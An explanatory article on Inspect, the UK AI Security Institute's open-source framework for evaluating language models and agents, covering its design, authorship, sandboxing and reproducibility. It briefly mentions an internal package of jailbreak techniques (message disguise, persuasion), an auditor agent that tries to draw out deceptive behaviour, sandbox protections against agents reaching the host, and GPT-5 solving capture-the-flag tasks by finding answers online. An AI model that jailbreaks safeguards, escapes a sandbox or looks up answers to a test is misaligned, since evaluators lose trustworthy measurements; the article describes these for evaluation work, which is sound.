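# The design of Inspect, the AI evaluation framework built by J.J. Allaire and Charles Teague

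## What is Inspect, and what problem was it built to solve?

Inspect is an open-source Python library for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that developers build from them. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, released it in May 2024. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and now develops Inspect with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. J.J. Allaire, the software engineer who founded the statistics-software company RStudio, created the library and led its development. Charles Teague, who has built products with Allaire on and off since 2002, is one of its main engineers.

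### Testing a model and testing an agent

An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores what an AI model or agent can do, such as solve math problems, or tends to do, such as refuse dangerous requests. It fixes in advance which questions to ask, how to ask them, and how to judge the answers. People can then compare two models, or one model before and after a change, which they can't do with impressions from typing questions into a chatbot.

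The simplest kind of evaluation is a list of questions with known answers. HellaSwag, a benchmark (a published evaluation that many groups run), tests common sense about physical situations. It presents the start of a scene and several possible continuations, and a program checks whether the model picked the correct letter. Free-text answers are harder to judge. The current documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, includes a small dataset with a question about how to store passwords securely. The reference answer is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". A good reply might share few of those words, so a language model judges whether the reply agrees with the reference. The grader can be wrong, and in this example it is the model being tested unless the user names another.

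An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools and seeing the results until it finishes or reaches a limit. The documentation's example is a "capture the flag" exercise from computer security. The evaluator places the model in a sandbox, an isolated Linux machine that contains a hidden string of text. The model proposes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command based on that output. It can submit up to three answers, and the run stops after 30 messages.

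This test is easy to score, since a program only has to check whether the submitted answer contains the hidden string, but it is harder to run. A list of questions needs little more than a connection to the model. The agent test needs a fresh machine for each attempt, set up the same way every time and isolated so that the model's commands cannot damage the evaluator's own computer. It also needs a record of each step, because a score of "incorrect" doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill, ran out of messages or had a broken tool. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in November 2024 that benchmarks of this kind had been time-consuming and complex to set up.

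### The tools of early 2024

Software for running evaluations existed before Inspect. In his workshop slides, *Intro to Inspect* (2024), Allaire names two examples, OpenAI Evals and the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI. He describes both as frameworks embedded in benchmark suites, meaning that the code for running tests comes with a collection of tests. He writes that Inspect is similar in function, but that he designed it "from the ground up for development of more complex evals".

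That is a statement of intent, and Allaire gives no example of an evaluation that either older framework could not run. He compares them with Inspect in a single bullet point. He also borrowed from earlier work, despite the phrase "from the ground up." He credits OpenAI Evals with the idea of the solver, the function that produces the model's answer, and says that Inspect makes it more general. His workshop versions of three well-known benchmarks follow code from another OpenAI repository, simple-evals. The slides do show the sort of test he had in mind. One example gives a model tools to decompile and disassemble programs and keeps it working until it finds a flag. Another wraps an agent from LangChain, an outside library, so that Inspect can test it unchanged.

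Organisations also kept their benchmark code to themselves, a problem that no single framework's features could fix. Allaire says this led to duplicated work, a lack of peer review and fewer evaluations than people in the field wanted, and that organisations had no shared standards of measurement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had for example spent about a year on its own framework and run tens of thousands of test cases with it. It dropped that framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* it lists avoiding duplicated effort as the first advantage of the move.

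Allaire's workshop code shows that the same benchmark can be run in different ways. For GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the code shows the model ten worked examples before each question by default, but a user can ask for five or none. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it shuffles the answer options and asks every question four times. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the user decides whether the model reasons step by step before it answers. All of these choices can change the score. Without shared standards, two laboratories that each write their own version may make different choices but publish their scores under the same benchmark name.

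### What the builders wanted

Allaire sums up the purpose of Inspect in the slides as "bridging research and production". Production here means running a finished suite of evaluations reliably and repeatedly as new models arrive. He wanted to give researchers a very good development experience and to have the evaluations they wrote run reproducibly at scale. He also wanted the parts people write for one evaluation to be reusable in many others. These are Allaire's descriptions and can't be assumed to be Teague's as well.

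Allaire has emphasised different motivations to different audiences. Husain (2025) reports in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that Allaire stressed reproducibility in a 2025 guest lecture to a course on evaluations, especially for large-scale testing of the most advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a direct interest in this, since it runs thousands of such evaluations. In the institute's later announcement, *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Allaire speaks of cooperation instead, and says he wanted "a strong technical foundation for governments, researchers, and labs". The two aims are connected, because organisations can hardly pool their results if they cannot repeat each other's tests.

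An evaluation is reproducible if a second evaluator can repeat the procedure and get scores that agree within the range that chance allows. The individual answers can still differ, even with the same test and the same model, because a language model's output is partly random. This is one reason to ask each GPQA question four times.

Reuse is the most concrete of the aims. The slides mention "sheppard", an internal AISI package of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. One disguises the message and another uses persuasion. Someone who has written a test of security advice can add a jailbreak from the package with an import and one extra line to see whether the model behaves differently. Without the package, every team would have to write these techniques again.

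The aims are hard to achieve together, as Allaire acknowledges in the slides. Researchers develop an evaluation by trying things out, often in a notebook, a document in which the user runs pieces of code in any order and sees the results at once. In his example, a researcher tries two sets of instructions for the model, two for the grader, and two grader models. A few lines of code run all eight combinations and plot the scores. This is an excellent way to learn that the wording of the grader's instructions matters, but the test is hard to repeat because the plotted result depends on which pieces of code the researcher ran, in what order, and what they have edited since.

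If a tool forbade exploratory work in notebooks, researchers would presumably do it elsewhere and rewrite the test afterwards, possibly introducing errors. Allaire's alternative is "a continuum of workflows that transition well into each other". The researcher wraps the notebook code in a named function whose parameters are the things worth varying. A colleague can then run the test from the command line with chosen values for those parameters, and a program can find it and run it as part of a suite.

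In the slides, the grader model is one of three things that vary in the notebook, but it is fixed in the named function, so that variation is lost. Researchers who turn an exploration into a repeatable test have to decide which variations to keep, and no software can decide that for them. They can also skip this step and publish a score straight from the notebook.

Reusing code can also make an evaluation harder to repeat. An evaluation that imports a shared package may behave differently whenever the package's code changes, unless the evaluation's author specifies an exact version. For example, Allaire fixed the version of LangChain in his workshop materials but not the version of Inspect, so anyone who installs them now will get a newer Inspect than the one he taught with. The interface has since changed, and the current documentation gives a task a "solver" where the workshop code gives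 it a "plan".

### The release of May 2024

Allaire joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as a staff engineer in 2024, and Husain describes the period in which Allaire developed Inspect as a sabbatical. AISI officially released Inspect on 10 May 2024. Its brief notice, *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*, lists features for writing prompts, using tools, holding multi-turn conversations and grading answers with a model. AISI published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

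Allaire's *Case Study* (2024), written for OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology, explains why AISI, a government body, gives away its testing software. The first reason is trust. Policymakers may be sceptical of AI and of those who test it, and open code lets independent researchers check the methods. Allaire also expects outside contributions to improve the methods, and free access to bring in organisations that would otherwise stay away. He acknowledges an institutional motive as well, saying that the approach makes AISI a "thought leader in AI safety", with influence over the standards that others follow.

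Contributor numbers support the argument about participation. Allaire counted more than 50 contributors six months after the release, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported more than 240. The argument about trust needs a qualification. Allaire says outsiders can review and validate both the platform's methods and its results. The framework's open code lets them do this for the methods, but a particular AISI result may also depend on material the institute has kept private, such as the sheppard package. There may be good reasons to keep a collection of working jailbreaks private, but outsiders who have only the framework cannot fully check a result that depends on it.

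### Who built it

AISI asks people to cite the institute as Inspect's author and names no individuals, so the official credit doesn't show who did what. Allaire's role is well documented. His *Case Study* describes him as leading the development of Inspect, and AISI calls him its creator. The main evidence for Teague's role is the record of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers can review before someone merges them.

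Many people contributed to Inspect, but a very small group did most of the work. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page of statistics about the code repository, counts 1,613 pull requests from 155 accounts. Three accounts opened 1,000 of these, or 62%: "jjallaire" (475) and "jjallaire-aisi" (180), both under Allaire's name, and "dragonstyle" (345). The next most active contributor opened 75. The page has no exact date, but a copy from June 2026 lists its last update as nine months earlier, so the figures probably date from about September 2025.

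The "Dragonstyle" account probably belongs to Teague, though the evidence is thin. A machine-written profile from Exceeds AI links the account to a "Chris Teague", which has the right surname but the wrong first name. The profile credits this developer with the interface for browsing long transcripts, the management of logs and the integration with VS Code, a popular code editor. It also describes him as leading the engineering of the whole platform, a role that AISI's own publications give to Allaire. Because the profile gets his name wrong, there is little reason to trust it over AISI's publications.

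Even if the account is his, the counts are weak evidence of who designed Inspect. A pull request counts as one whether it corrects a typing error or adds an entire subsystem. Two people may also settle a question in conversation, after which either of them could write the code. Contributors opened 1,403 of the 1,613 pull requests in the twelve months before the count, but Allaire's 2024 workshop slides already included Inspect's basic structure of datasets, solvers and scorers (the functions that judge the output). The counts therefore mostly reflect the growth of a design whose outline already existed.

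Allaire has since extended the work beyond government. According to a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Joseph J. Allaire*, he co-founded Meridian Research Labs in 2025 as a US charity, or 501(c)(3), to build open-source tools for AI research and evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute also calls him a founder of Meridian Labs. Neither source names his co-founders or mentions a role for Teague, so it is unconfirmed whether he is involved.

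Meridian also develops Petri, a set of tests for tendencies such as deception, which it took over from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic said it handed Petri over because people would see the results as more neutral if no AI company controlled the tool. Inspect never had this problem, since it began in a government institute. AISI and Meridian develop Inspect jointly, and its code remains in a British government GitHub account.

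## How is an evaluation put together?

An Inspect evaluation is a Python function that returns a task. The task joins a dataset, which supplies the test cases, to a solver that produces an answer for each case and a scorer that judges the answer. Here is a small invented evaluation in the current syntax:

```python
@task
def capitals():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("capitals.csv"),
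        solver=[
            system_message("Reply with the name of the city only."),
            generate(),
        ],
        scorer=match(),
    )
```

The `@task` line registers the function under its name. Each row of the file is one test case, or sample, with the question in the `input` column and the right answer in the `target` column.

### From sample to score

Suppose the first row asks for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" as the target. Inspect reads the row as a sample and uses it to build a `TaskState`, an object that holds the conversation so far and the model's latest output. At first the conversation contains only the question, and there is no output. The first solver, `system_message()`, puts its instruction before the question and returns the state. The second, `generate()`, sends both messages to the model, adds the reply to the conversation and stores it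 as the output. The scorer, `match()`, checks whether the output ends with the target, ignoring differences in case and spacing, and marks the sample correct or incorrect. After all the samples are scored, Inspect combines the scores into metrics such as accuracy, the share of correct answers.

Every solver has the same signature:

```python
async def solve(state: TaskState, generate: Generate) -> TaskState
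```

A solver takes the state and a function for calling the model, and it returns the state. The `async` keyword lets Inspect work on other samples while one waits for the model's reply. Because a solver returns the same kind of object it receives, users can chain solvers together, with each starting from the state the previous one returned. A solver doesn't have to call the model. For example, `chain_of_thought()` only rewrites the question to ask for step-by-step reasoning. A solver can also mark the state as completed, in which case Inspect skips the remaining solvers.

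Allaire doesn't explain how his solver is more general than the one in OpenAI Evals, but under its signature a solver can be anything from a function that adds one sentence to a prompt to one that runs an agent for hundreds of steps.

### One dataset, two tests: the Honeycomb example

In a fuller example from Allaire's *Inspect* workshop code, the model has to turn plain-English requests into queries for Honeycomb, a platform on which software companies search records of how their systems behave. The dataset has about 2,300 requests, each with a list of the data columns that the query may use. Inspect keeps this list in the sample's metadata. The samples have no target, because several different queries could serve the same request.

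The solver has three steps. The first adds a system message that introduces the job. The second, a custom solver called `prompt_with_schema()`, places the request and its columns inside a long template that contains the rules of the query language and some sample queries. The third, `generate()`, calls the model. Two tasks share this dataset and solver and differ only in the scorer.

The first task, `validate`, scores each query with ordinary code from the course in which Allaire was teaching. The code checks that the query is well-formed, that it uses only permitted operations, and that its columns appear in the list. This is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it can miss invalid columns. The code receives the list as one long string, so a query that uses a column called `name` passes even if the only similar column is `service.name`.

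A well-formed query can also answer the wrong question, so the second task, `critique`, sends the user's request, the columns and the query to a grader model, which writes a short critique and a verdict of "good" or "bad". The grader's instructions include more than a dozen worked examples. In one, which has a verdict of "bad", a user asks for the slowest trace (the record of one request's path through a system). The query finds the longest duration but doesn't group the results by trace, so the user would learn how long the slowest trace took but not which trace it was.

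The critique can catch mistakes that the code check can't, but it can also be wrong. In one of the worked examples, the critique faults a query for grouping its results by `error` when the query groups them by `name`. If the grader's reply isn't in the required format, the scorer marks the query incorrect, so the tested model loses a point for the grader's mistake. The default grader is GPT-4 Turbo in the script version of the code and Claude 3 Opus in the notebook version.

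Suppose a user runs `validate` on 200 requests and 140 of the queries pass, an accuracy of 70%. The standard error, which measures how far the result might move with a different random draw of requests, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. This gives a 95% range of roughly 64% to 76%, which doesn't account for mistakes by the grader. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be about 1 point with all 2,300 requests and about 9 points with 25, the number that Allaire's notebook uses for the critique task. His two Honeycomb scorers report only accuracy, so users have to calculate the standard error themselves. Most of the built-in scorers now report both.

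Allaire needed only one new scorer and a three-line function to add the second test, which shows the benefit of separable parts. But the two scores are hard to combine. Each task shuffles the file separately and without a fixed seed, so two runs of 200 requests will mostly cover different ones, and the model writes new queries each time. These runs therefore can't show how many valid queries the grader would reject. A single task can now use the UK AI Security Institute's *multiple scorers*, which score the same answers and avoid a second round of model calls.

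### Ready-made parts and hand-written loops

In the 2025 lecture that Husain annotated, Allaire described two ways of using Inspect. At the high level, a user picks ready-made solvers and scorers and lists them in order, as in the examples so far. At the low level, the user writes the `solve` function and decides when to call the model, what to add to the conversation and when to stop.

A fixed list runs from top to bottom and can't react to what the model says, so any test with a branch or a loop in it needs some hand-written code. This invented solver gives the model up to two more tries if it says that it is unsure:

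```python
@solver
def retry_if_unsure(retries=2):
    async def solve(state, generate):
        state = await generate(state)
        for _ in range(retries):
            if "UNSURE" not in state.output.completion:
                break
            state.messages.append(
                ChatMessageUser(content="Please try once more.")
            )
            state = await generate(state)
        return state
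    return solve
```

The outer function takes the settings and returns the inner one, which is the solver itself. The `@solver` decorator registers the name and settings so that Inspect can log them. A user can put `retry_if_unsure()` in a list after `system_message()`, like any other solver, so a single task can combine the two levels.

Hand-written solvers make an evaluation harder to review, because a reader has to study each one to know what the test does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for contributors to a shared collection of benchmarks, advises against writing a custom solver, scorer or metric where a ready-made one will do.

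### Agents, tools and sandboxes

A task can use an agent as its solver. The capture-the-flag test uses `react()`, a built-in agent that takes a list of tools and a number of permitted attempts. `generate()` already runs the loop of tool calls and results, offering the model the tools listed in the `TaskState` and stopping when a reply requests none of them. `react()` adds the steps for submitting an answer and for trying again after a wrong one.

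The sandbox is part of the task rather than the solver, so a user can change the agent and keep the same environment. With `sandbox="docker"`, the built-in tools for shell commands and Python run inside a Docker container on the evaluator's machine. Inspect also has a "local" option, which provides no isolation because commands run in the same file system as the evaluation. In the lecture, Allaire warned against using it unless the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

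A container's safety depends on its settings. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), Docker sandboxes began blocking writable connections to the host's folders by default on 14 October 2026. A release the next day stopped Inspect from unpacking archives on the host when an agent controlled their contents. Evaluators who run dangerous-capability tests on older versions have weaker protection than they may assume.

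Inspect can also test agents that other people wrote. For LangChain, Allaire's workshop code gives the agent an object that works like a LangChain chat model but forwards each call to Inspect. When the agent finishes, the code copies its messages and last output into the `TaskState`, where the scorer can read them as usual. The later "agent bridge" needs no separate adapter for each library. It intercepts the agent's calls to OpenAI's API and sends them to whichever model the user is testing. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, can now run inside Inspect.

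In the workshop version, a "plan" was a list of solvers with an optional cleanup function. The developers deprecated the plan in version 0.3.31, in late September 2024, and added a `chain()` function that joins several solvers into a single solver. A task has one slot that accepts a single call to the model, a chain, a hand-written loop or an agent. Cleanup became a setting of the task.

### How freely the parts combine

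The single solver slot makes it easy to try different strategies on the same test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* shows a capture-the-flag task whose default solver is a plain tool loop. Adding `--solver=ctf_agent` to the command replaces the loop with an agent without changing the task's code. The swap works well here because the scorer only checks whether the answer contains the hidden string, and a model that has found the string will almost certainly include it.

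Many scorers need more than that, such as the one for mathematics problems in the *Inspect* tutorial. It uses a model to judge whether two expressions are equivalent, since "2x+3" and "3+2x" are both right. The scorer looks for the answer on a last line that begins with "ANSWER:", which the model being evaluated writes only because a solver earlier in the list includes that instruction. If a user swaps in a solver without it, the evaluated model can solve every problem and still score close to zero.

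Soon after the May 2024 release, an early user who was new to evaluations published a walk-through of Inspect. It was otherwise favourable, but the user found it unusual that the scorer was not independent of the plan, and raised an issue on GitHub. The user was right that the two were not independent, and the objection still applies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* says to always pair the multiple-choice solver with the `choice()` scorer, and it also allows a solver to do its own scoring where solving and scoring are closely tied.

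Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because any program that extracts an answer from free text needs a rule for finding it, and somebody has to tell the model where to put it. In practice, it matters more whether a user notices a mismatch. Some mismatches raise an error, as when `choice()` is given a sample with no answer options, but others are easier to miss. When the required pattern is missing, the `pattern()` and `answer()` scorers described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* mark the sample incorrect, and it counts as zero in the accuracy, just as a wrong answer does. They also record the reason as an invalid response format, so a user can tell the two apart by reading the individual results.

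Shuffling answer options creates a dependency between parts of an evaluation, and the developers have changed which part handles it. Shuffling stops a model from gaining by a preference for, say, option A, but some component must then translate the model's letter back to the original order. In Allaire's 2024 slides, the solver did this by overwriting the model's output, so the scorer never received the letter the model had chosen. Later, the `choice()` scorer did the translation. The current guide recommends shuffling when Inspect loads the dataset, which changes the target to match, so neither the solver nor the scorer has to translate the letter.

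A task has a separate `setup` slot for solvers that run even when the user replaces the main one. Authors could put an instruction about answer format there so that a careless swap doesn't remove it. This doesn't help with `multiple_choice()`, which writes the prompt and calls the model in one step. The scorer is harder to replace than the solver. No command-line option changes it during a run, although a user can adapt the task in code or score the finished log again. This difference seems sensible, because replacing the scorer changes what counts as success rather than how the model attempts the test.

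Even when the formats agree, a ready-made part can change what a test measures. The built-in `self_critique()` solver has a model criticise the first answer and then asks for a better one. Its default instructions define a good answer as one that "NEVER refuses to answer". This is harmless in a mathematics test, but in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it would push the model to answer them. AISI has an internal package of prompting techniques that it uses to change what a test measures on purpose.

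Allaire's Honeycomb code also has a mismatch, which the shared signature doesn't prevent because it ensures only that the parts will run together. The grader's instructions contain a slot for the user's request, and the critique scorer fills it from the first user message. By then `prompt_with_schema()` has overwritten that message with its long template. Instead of a short phrase such as "slow requests", the grader gets the query rules, the columns and all the sample queries, with the real request near the end. A capable grader may still find the request, and the effect on the scores is unknown. Inspect keeps the original text in a separate field for this situation, and `self_critique()` reads it from there.

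### What others made of it

Apollo Research's own framework prioritized type safety, and Apollo disagreed with Inspect's design for not doing so. In a type-safe program, the author declares what kind of data each part takes and returns, so a checking tool can find mismatches before the program runs. Apollo gives no example, but the Honeycomb solver provides one. It looks for an entry called "columns" in the sample's metadata, and anyone who reuses it with a dataset that lacks the entry will find out only when the run fails. Inspect's developers have since given types some attention, and a release of 31 October 2026 fixes a problem that a type checker reported under its strictest setting.

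Apollo probably announced its switch to Inspect between August 2024 and February 2025, judging by the length of its trial and its use of AISI's old name. It expected to have less control over design and wait longer for new features, and thought moving its existing tests might take weeks. It wrote that, in the worst case, differences over design could seriously slow its work. It switched anyway because the trial had shown that Inspect could handle its tests at scale, and because it expected to get features, such as secure sandboxes for agents, that would have taken it months to build. Converting its tests to the frameworks its partners used had also been painful.

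The developers' support seems to have mattered a good deal to Apollo, which describes getting answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and some features the morning after it asked for them. This is good evidence that a demanding user could work with Inspect at the time, though Apollo wrote it when it adopted the framework, not after years of use. Fast support is also hard for a small team to keep up as the number of users grows.

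Inspect Evals, the shared collection of benchmarks, offers more than 200 ready-to-run evaluations, so a user can test a model on a well-known benchmark with one command. It began in 2024 with contributions from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Another London nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains it. AISI's *Technical Contribution Guide* sets testing standards and requires contributors to track versions of each task. Its *AGENTS.md* requires contributors' AI coding agents to submit code as a draft, work through a checklist and label any comment that an AI wrote.

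In Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the collection's maintainers now accept code changes only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs that demonstrate it. People who write new evaluations can keep the code elsewhere and add an entry to a register that points to it. The register lets the collection grow without the maintainers taking on every new benchmark, but it leaves more of the upkeep to the people who write the evaluations. Registered evaluations share Inspect's format but may differ a lot in quality.

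Petri, Meridian's set of behavioural tests, uses a much larger program as its solver. In Petri's *Auditor Agent*, one model, the auditor, tries to draw harmful or deceptive behaviour out of a second model, the target. The auditor's tools act on its conversation with the target, whereas the capture-the-flag agent's tools act on a Linux machine. The auditor can set the target's system message and roll the conversation back to an earlier point to try another approach. It has up to 15 turns by default. The user chooses a model for each role, so the same auditor can question many targets.

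## How can the same evaluation be run on another model and checked later?

An Inspect task usually leaves open which model it will test. The user names the model when starting the run, in the form "provider/model":

```bash
inspect eval capitals.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval capitals.py --model anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6
```

These commands put the same questions to a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, with the same solvers and scorer. The user needs an API key and a Python package for each company, but doesn't have to edit the task.

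### One interface for many providers

Each company's service accepts requests in its own format. Inspect keeps the conversation, the tool definitions and settings such as temperature in a common format, translates them for the chosen service, and translates the reply back. Solvers and scorers can therefore work with the same `TaskState` whichever model answers. Husain reports that Allaire called this a "very deep universal LLM interface" in his lecture.

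Allaire's 2024 slides, *Inspect*, list ten model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own machine. The current *Inspect* documentation lists more than 20. Users can also write their own provider for a model that Inspect doesn't cover.

The services differ even when they are used through the same interface. For example, OpenAI's web search lets a user set how much search material the model receives, while Anthropic's has a limit on the number of searches. Two models with "web search" therefore have somewhat different tools. If the user leaves a setting such as temperature blank, each provider applies its own default.

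A setting that all providers accept can still work for one model but not another. For example, the multiple-choice solver in Allaire's slides limits the reply to one token, which is a word or part of a word. That is enough for a model that answers "B" immediately, but a model that reasons first could hit the limit before it gives a letter.

In tests like the password example, the tested model grades itself by default, so changing the model also changes the grader. Adding `--model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro` to each command keeps the grader the same. The option is easy to forget because the runs finish normally without it.

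### The agent bridge

Agents built outside Inspect are harder to move between models because their developers often write them for one company's API. The agent bridge gets around this by redirecting their model calls, and also lets Inspect log each call.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* describes two versions of the bridge. The first is for Python agents that run in the same process as Inspect. It temporarily alters the model provider's client library so that requests for a model called "inspect" go to Inspect instead of the provider. The second is for agents that run in a sandbox, which can be written in any programming language. Inspect starts a proxy server inside the sandbox, the evaluator gives the agent that server's address in place of the provider's, and the server relays each request to Inspect. Both versions accept requests in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's formats.

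The sandbox version of the bridge changes how some agents behave. Claude Code makes background calls to a smaller model, and the tested model answers those calls too unless the evaluator maps the smaller model's name to another model. The bridge also discards the agent's settings for temperature, reply length and reasoning effort, because the agent's developers chose them for a different model. It blocks web search that runs on the provider's servers unless the evaluator allows it, because such a search would bypass the sandbox's network restrictions.

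These are sensible defaults for comparing models, but they make Claude Code inside Inspect slightly different from the product customers use. An evaluator who wants a closer match can forward the agent's settings and assign the smaller model.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* package offers Claude Code and Codex CLI as ready-made agents that use this bridge. By default, the package downloads the current stable version of Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* page. Two runs a month apart may therefore test different versions of the agent, unless the evaluator specifies one.

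### What the log contains

Inspect writes an `EvalLog` for each task it runs. Allaire wanted the log to capture all the context people need to debug, analyse and reproduce the evaluation. The table compares the eight fields on his 2024 slide with the current format, which the UK AI Security Institute documents in *Log Files* and *inspect_ai.log*.

| Field | On the 2024 slide | In the current format |
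|---|---|---|
| `status` | Status of the run | Started, success, cancelled or error |
| `eval` | Task, model, creation time and other details | Includes the dataset, limits, Git commit and package versions |
| `plan` | Solvers and generation settings | Same content and name |
| `samples` | Each sample's input, output, target and score | Includes the conversation, events, errors, timings and any limit that stopped the sample |
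| `results` | Overall scores | Includes counts of scored and unscored samples |
| `stats` | Tokens used | Includes start and end times |
| `logging` | Program messages, such as warnings | No longer a top-level field |
| `error` | Error information | Error that stopped the run, with a traceback |

The slide's descriptions are brief, so some details in the last column may already have existed in 2024. The Git commit certainly did, because Allaire uses it elsewhere in the slides.

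The current format also has a field that lists settings someone changed while the evaluation was running, and another that marks a log as containing samples a reviewer has declared invalid. If a reviewer corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score and the reviewer's name and reason. This helps colleagues follow each other's corrections, but it doesn't prevent tampering, because anyone who has the file can load it, change a score directly and save it without leaving that history.

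Agent logs can get very large because an agent typically sends the whole conversation with every model call. If each call adds one message, 100 calls send 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, but only 100 of them are unique. Version 0.3.206 introduced a log format that stores repeated messages once and compresses the file better. AISI reports that this made typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

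By default, the log has the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. For other calls, it has the messages in Inspect's own format, so a reader might not be able to tell if Inspect mistranslated an unusual message late in a run. The `--log-model-api` option saves every raw call but makes the log file larger.

### Repeating a run from its log

Allaire makes a strong claim in the slides: if an evaluation ran from a Git repository, another person should be able to reproduce it with only the log. Git stores successive versions of code, called commits, and Inspect records the repository's address and the current commit. Allaire's procedure is a short Python script, which would look roughly like this with the current commands:

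```bash
inspect log export-config run.eval > run.yaml
git clone REPOSITORY eval-dir    # address from the log
cd eval-dir
git checkout COMMIT              # commit from the log
pip install -r requirements.txt
inspect eval --run-config ../run.yaml
```

The first line extracts the task, model and settings from the log. The next three fetch the code at the recorded commit, and the last two install the packages it needs and rerun the evaluation. Anyone who does this is running code that the log's author chose. AISI similarly warns people to use Inspect's own retry command only on logs they trust.

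The procedure fails if the commit doesn't contain all the code that ran. Researchers often edit a file and run it before they commit the change. Inspect's log flags uncommitted changes but doesn't include them, so a reader can see that the commit may be incomplete but can't recover the missing edits.

Data and packages can change as well. Allaire's GPQA code downloads its questions from a web address, and his GSM8K code gets them from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, without specifying a version. If the owner edits the data, running the same commit will test the model on different questions. The log keeps each sample's input, so a reader can compare the old questions with the new ones. The requirements file may also leave package versions open, as Allaire's workshop file does for Inspect itself. In that case, it is better to install the versions listed in the log.

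### Why the score can still change

Repeating the procedure exactly can still produce a different score. Three of Allaire's five workshop benchmarks set the temperature to 0.5, which leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words. His MMLU file also includes a suggested test on 500 randomly selected questions. It sets no seed, the number that makes a random selection repeatable, so a second run may use different questions.

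At an accuracy of 70%, the formula from the Honeycomb example gives a run of 500 questions a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or 2.9 points. About one pair of runs in 20 will therefore differ by more than 5.7 points, even when the test and the model are the same.

A fixed seed for the questions would remove part of this variation, though the model's replies could still vary. Allaire's GSM8K code already uses a fixed seed for its worked examples, so every run shows the model the same ten examples.

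A model grader adds more variation, because its verdicts can vary and its provider may update it. The log contains the original answers, so an evaluator can score them again with the old grader and a new one to see how much of a change in the score comes from the grader alone.

Evaluations are hardest to repeat when the model runs only on a company's servers. The log records the model name the evaluator requested, but the company decides what runs under that name. Allaire's slides include `claude-3-sonnet-20240229`, whose date identifies a version, and `mistral-large-latest`, a name meant to move to newer models. A company can also withdraw a dated version, and then no outsider can repeat the test. Evaluators can avoid this by using models whose files they can download and keep.

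For several providers, the log also stores an identifier for each request, which an evaluator can give the provider when asking what happened to that request. If a fallback model answered some of the calls, the log records that too.

Allaire's claim is therefore reasonable for the procedure if the model and the same versions of the code, data and packages are still available, but it doesn't extend to the score. Once a model is gone, a reader can still examine its recorded answers and grade them again, which is a weaker check than a new run but much better than having only a published percentage.

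### Interrupted runs and changing packages

Large evaluations often stop because of network errors or limits on how many requests a provider accepts. Allaire's 2024 slides show what he calls a "somewhat oversimplified" script that finds the failed logs and retries them. That July, the UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Suites* still left users to write their own program for retrying a whole suite.

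Eval sets, a later feature, do this with one command. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Sets*, Inspect retries failed tasks, reuses completed samples, and removes the logs of failed attempts once a task succeeds. If the whole job stops, the user can continue by running the same command again.

To reuse a finished sample, Inspect has to identify it in the new run. Allaire's GPQA code makes this simple by giving each question a permanent ID. His MATH code shuffles the questions and gives them no IDs, so question 7 in one run may be a different question in the next. Inspect doesn't reuse samples if it detects that its own shuffle function has run, but it can't detect shuffling done any other way, so a retry could then attach old results to the wrong questions.

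Retries can also bias a score. If an agent's command crashes its sandbox and the evaluator repeats the sample until it finishes, the final score leaves out a failure the agent caused. Repeating a sample after a network error is harmless. Someone has to look at the errors to tell these cases apart, preferably before Inspect removes the failed logs.

A sudden crash, such as a power failure, can also lose finished samples that Inspect hasn't yet written to the log. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* treats this as a separate problem, and Inspect now has a function that looks for the missing samples in a temporary database. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect eval-retry* describes optional checkpoints for agents that work for a long time on one sample. A retry can resume from these checkpoints, which are saved every 500,000 tokens by default.

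Inspect Flow, a companion package from Meridian, deals with package changes between runs. According to Meridian Labs' *Spec*, the user lists the tasks, models and settings in one file, and Flow turns it into an eval set. By default, Flow uses the packages already on the machine and saves a list of them with the logs. On request, it builds a virtual environment, a separate set of packages for that run, and deletes it afterwards.

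A new environment may contain different package versions, because the installer can pick newer releases each time. Meridian Labs' *Advanced* therefore recommends exact package versions, a stated version of Python and a lockfile, which lists the version of every package. It also includes an example script that stops a run if there are uncommitted changes, which Inspect's flag only reports. Users have to add the script themselves, and it checks only the repositories that contain Flow's configuration files, so a task from another repository could still have uncommitted changes.

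### Faults that a score hides

A repeatable evaluation can still mislead. A model may fail because it refused the task or a tool broke, rather than because it lacked skill. Passes can also be misleading. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, by finding the solution online.

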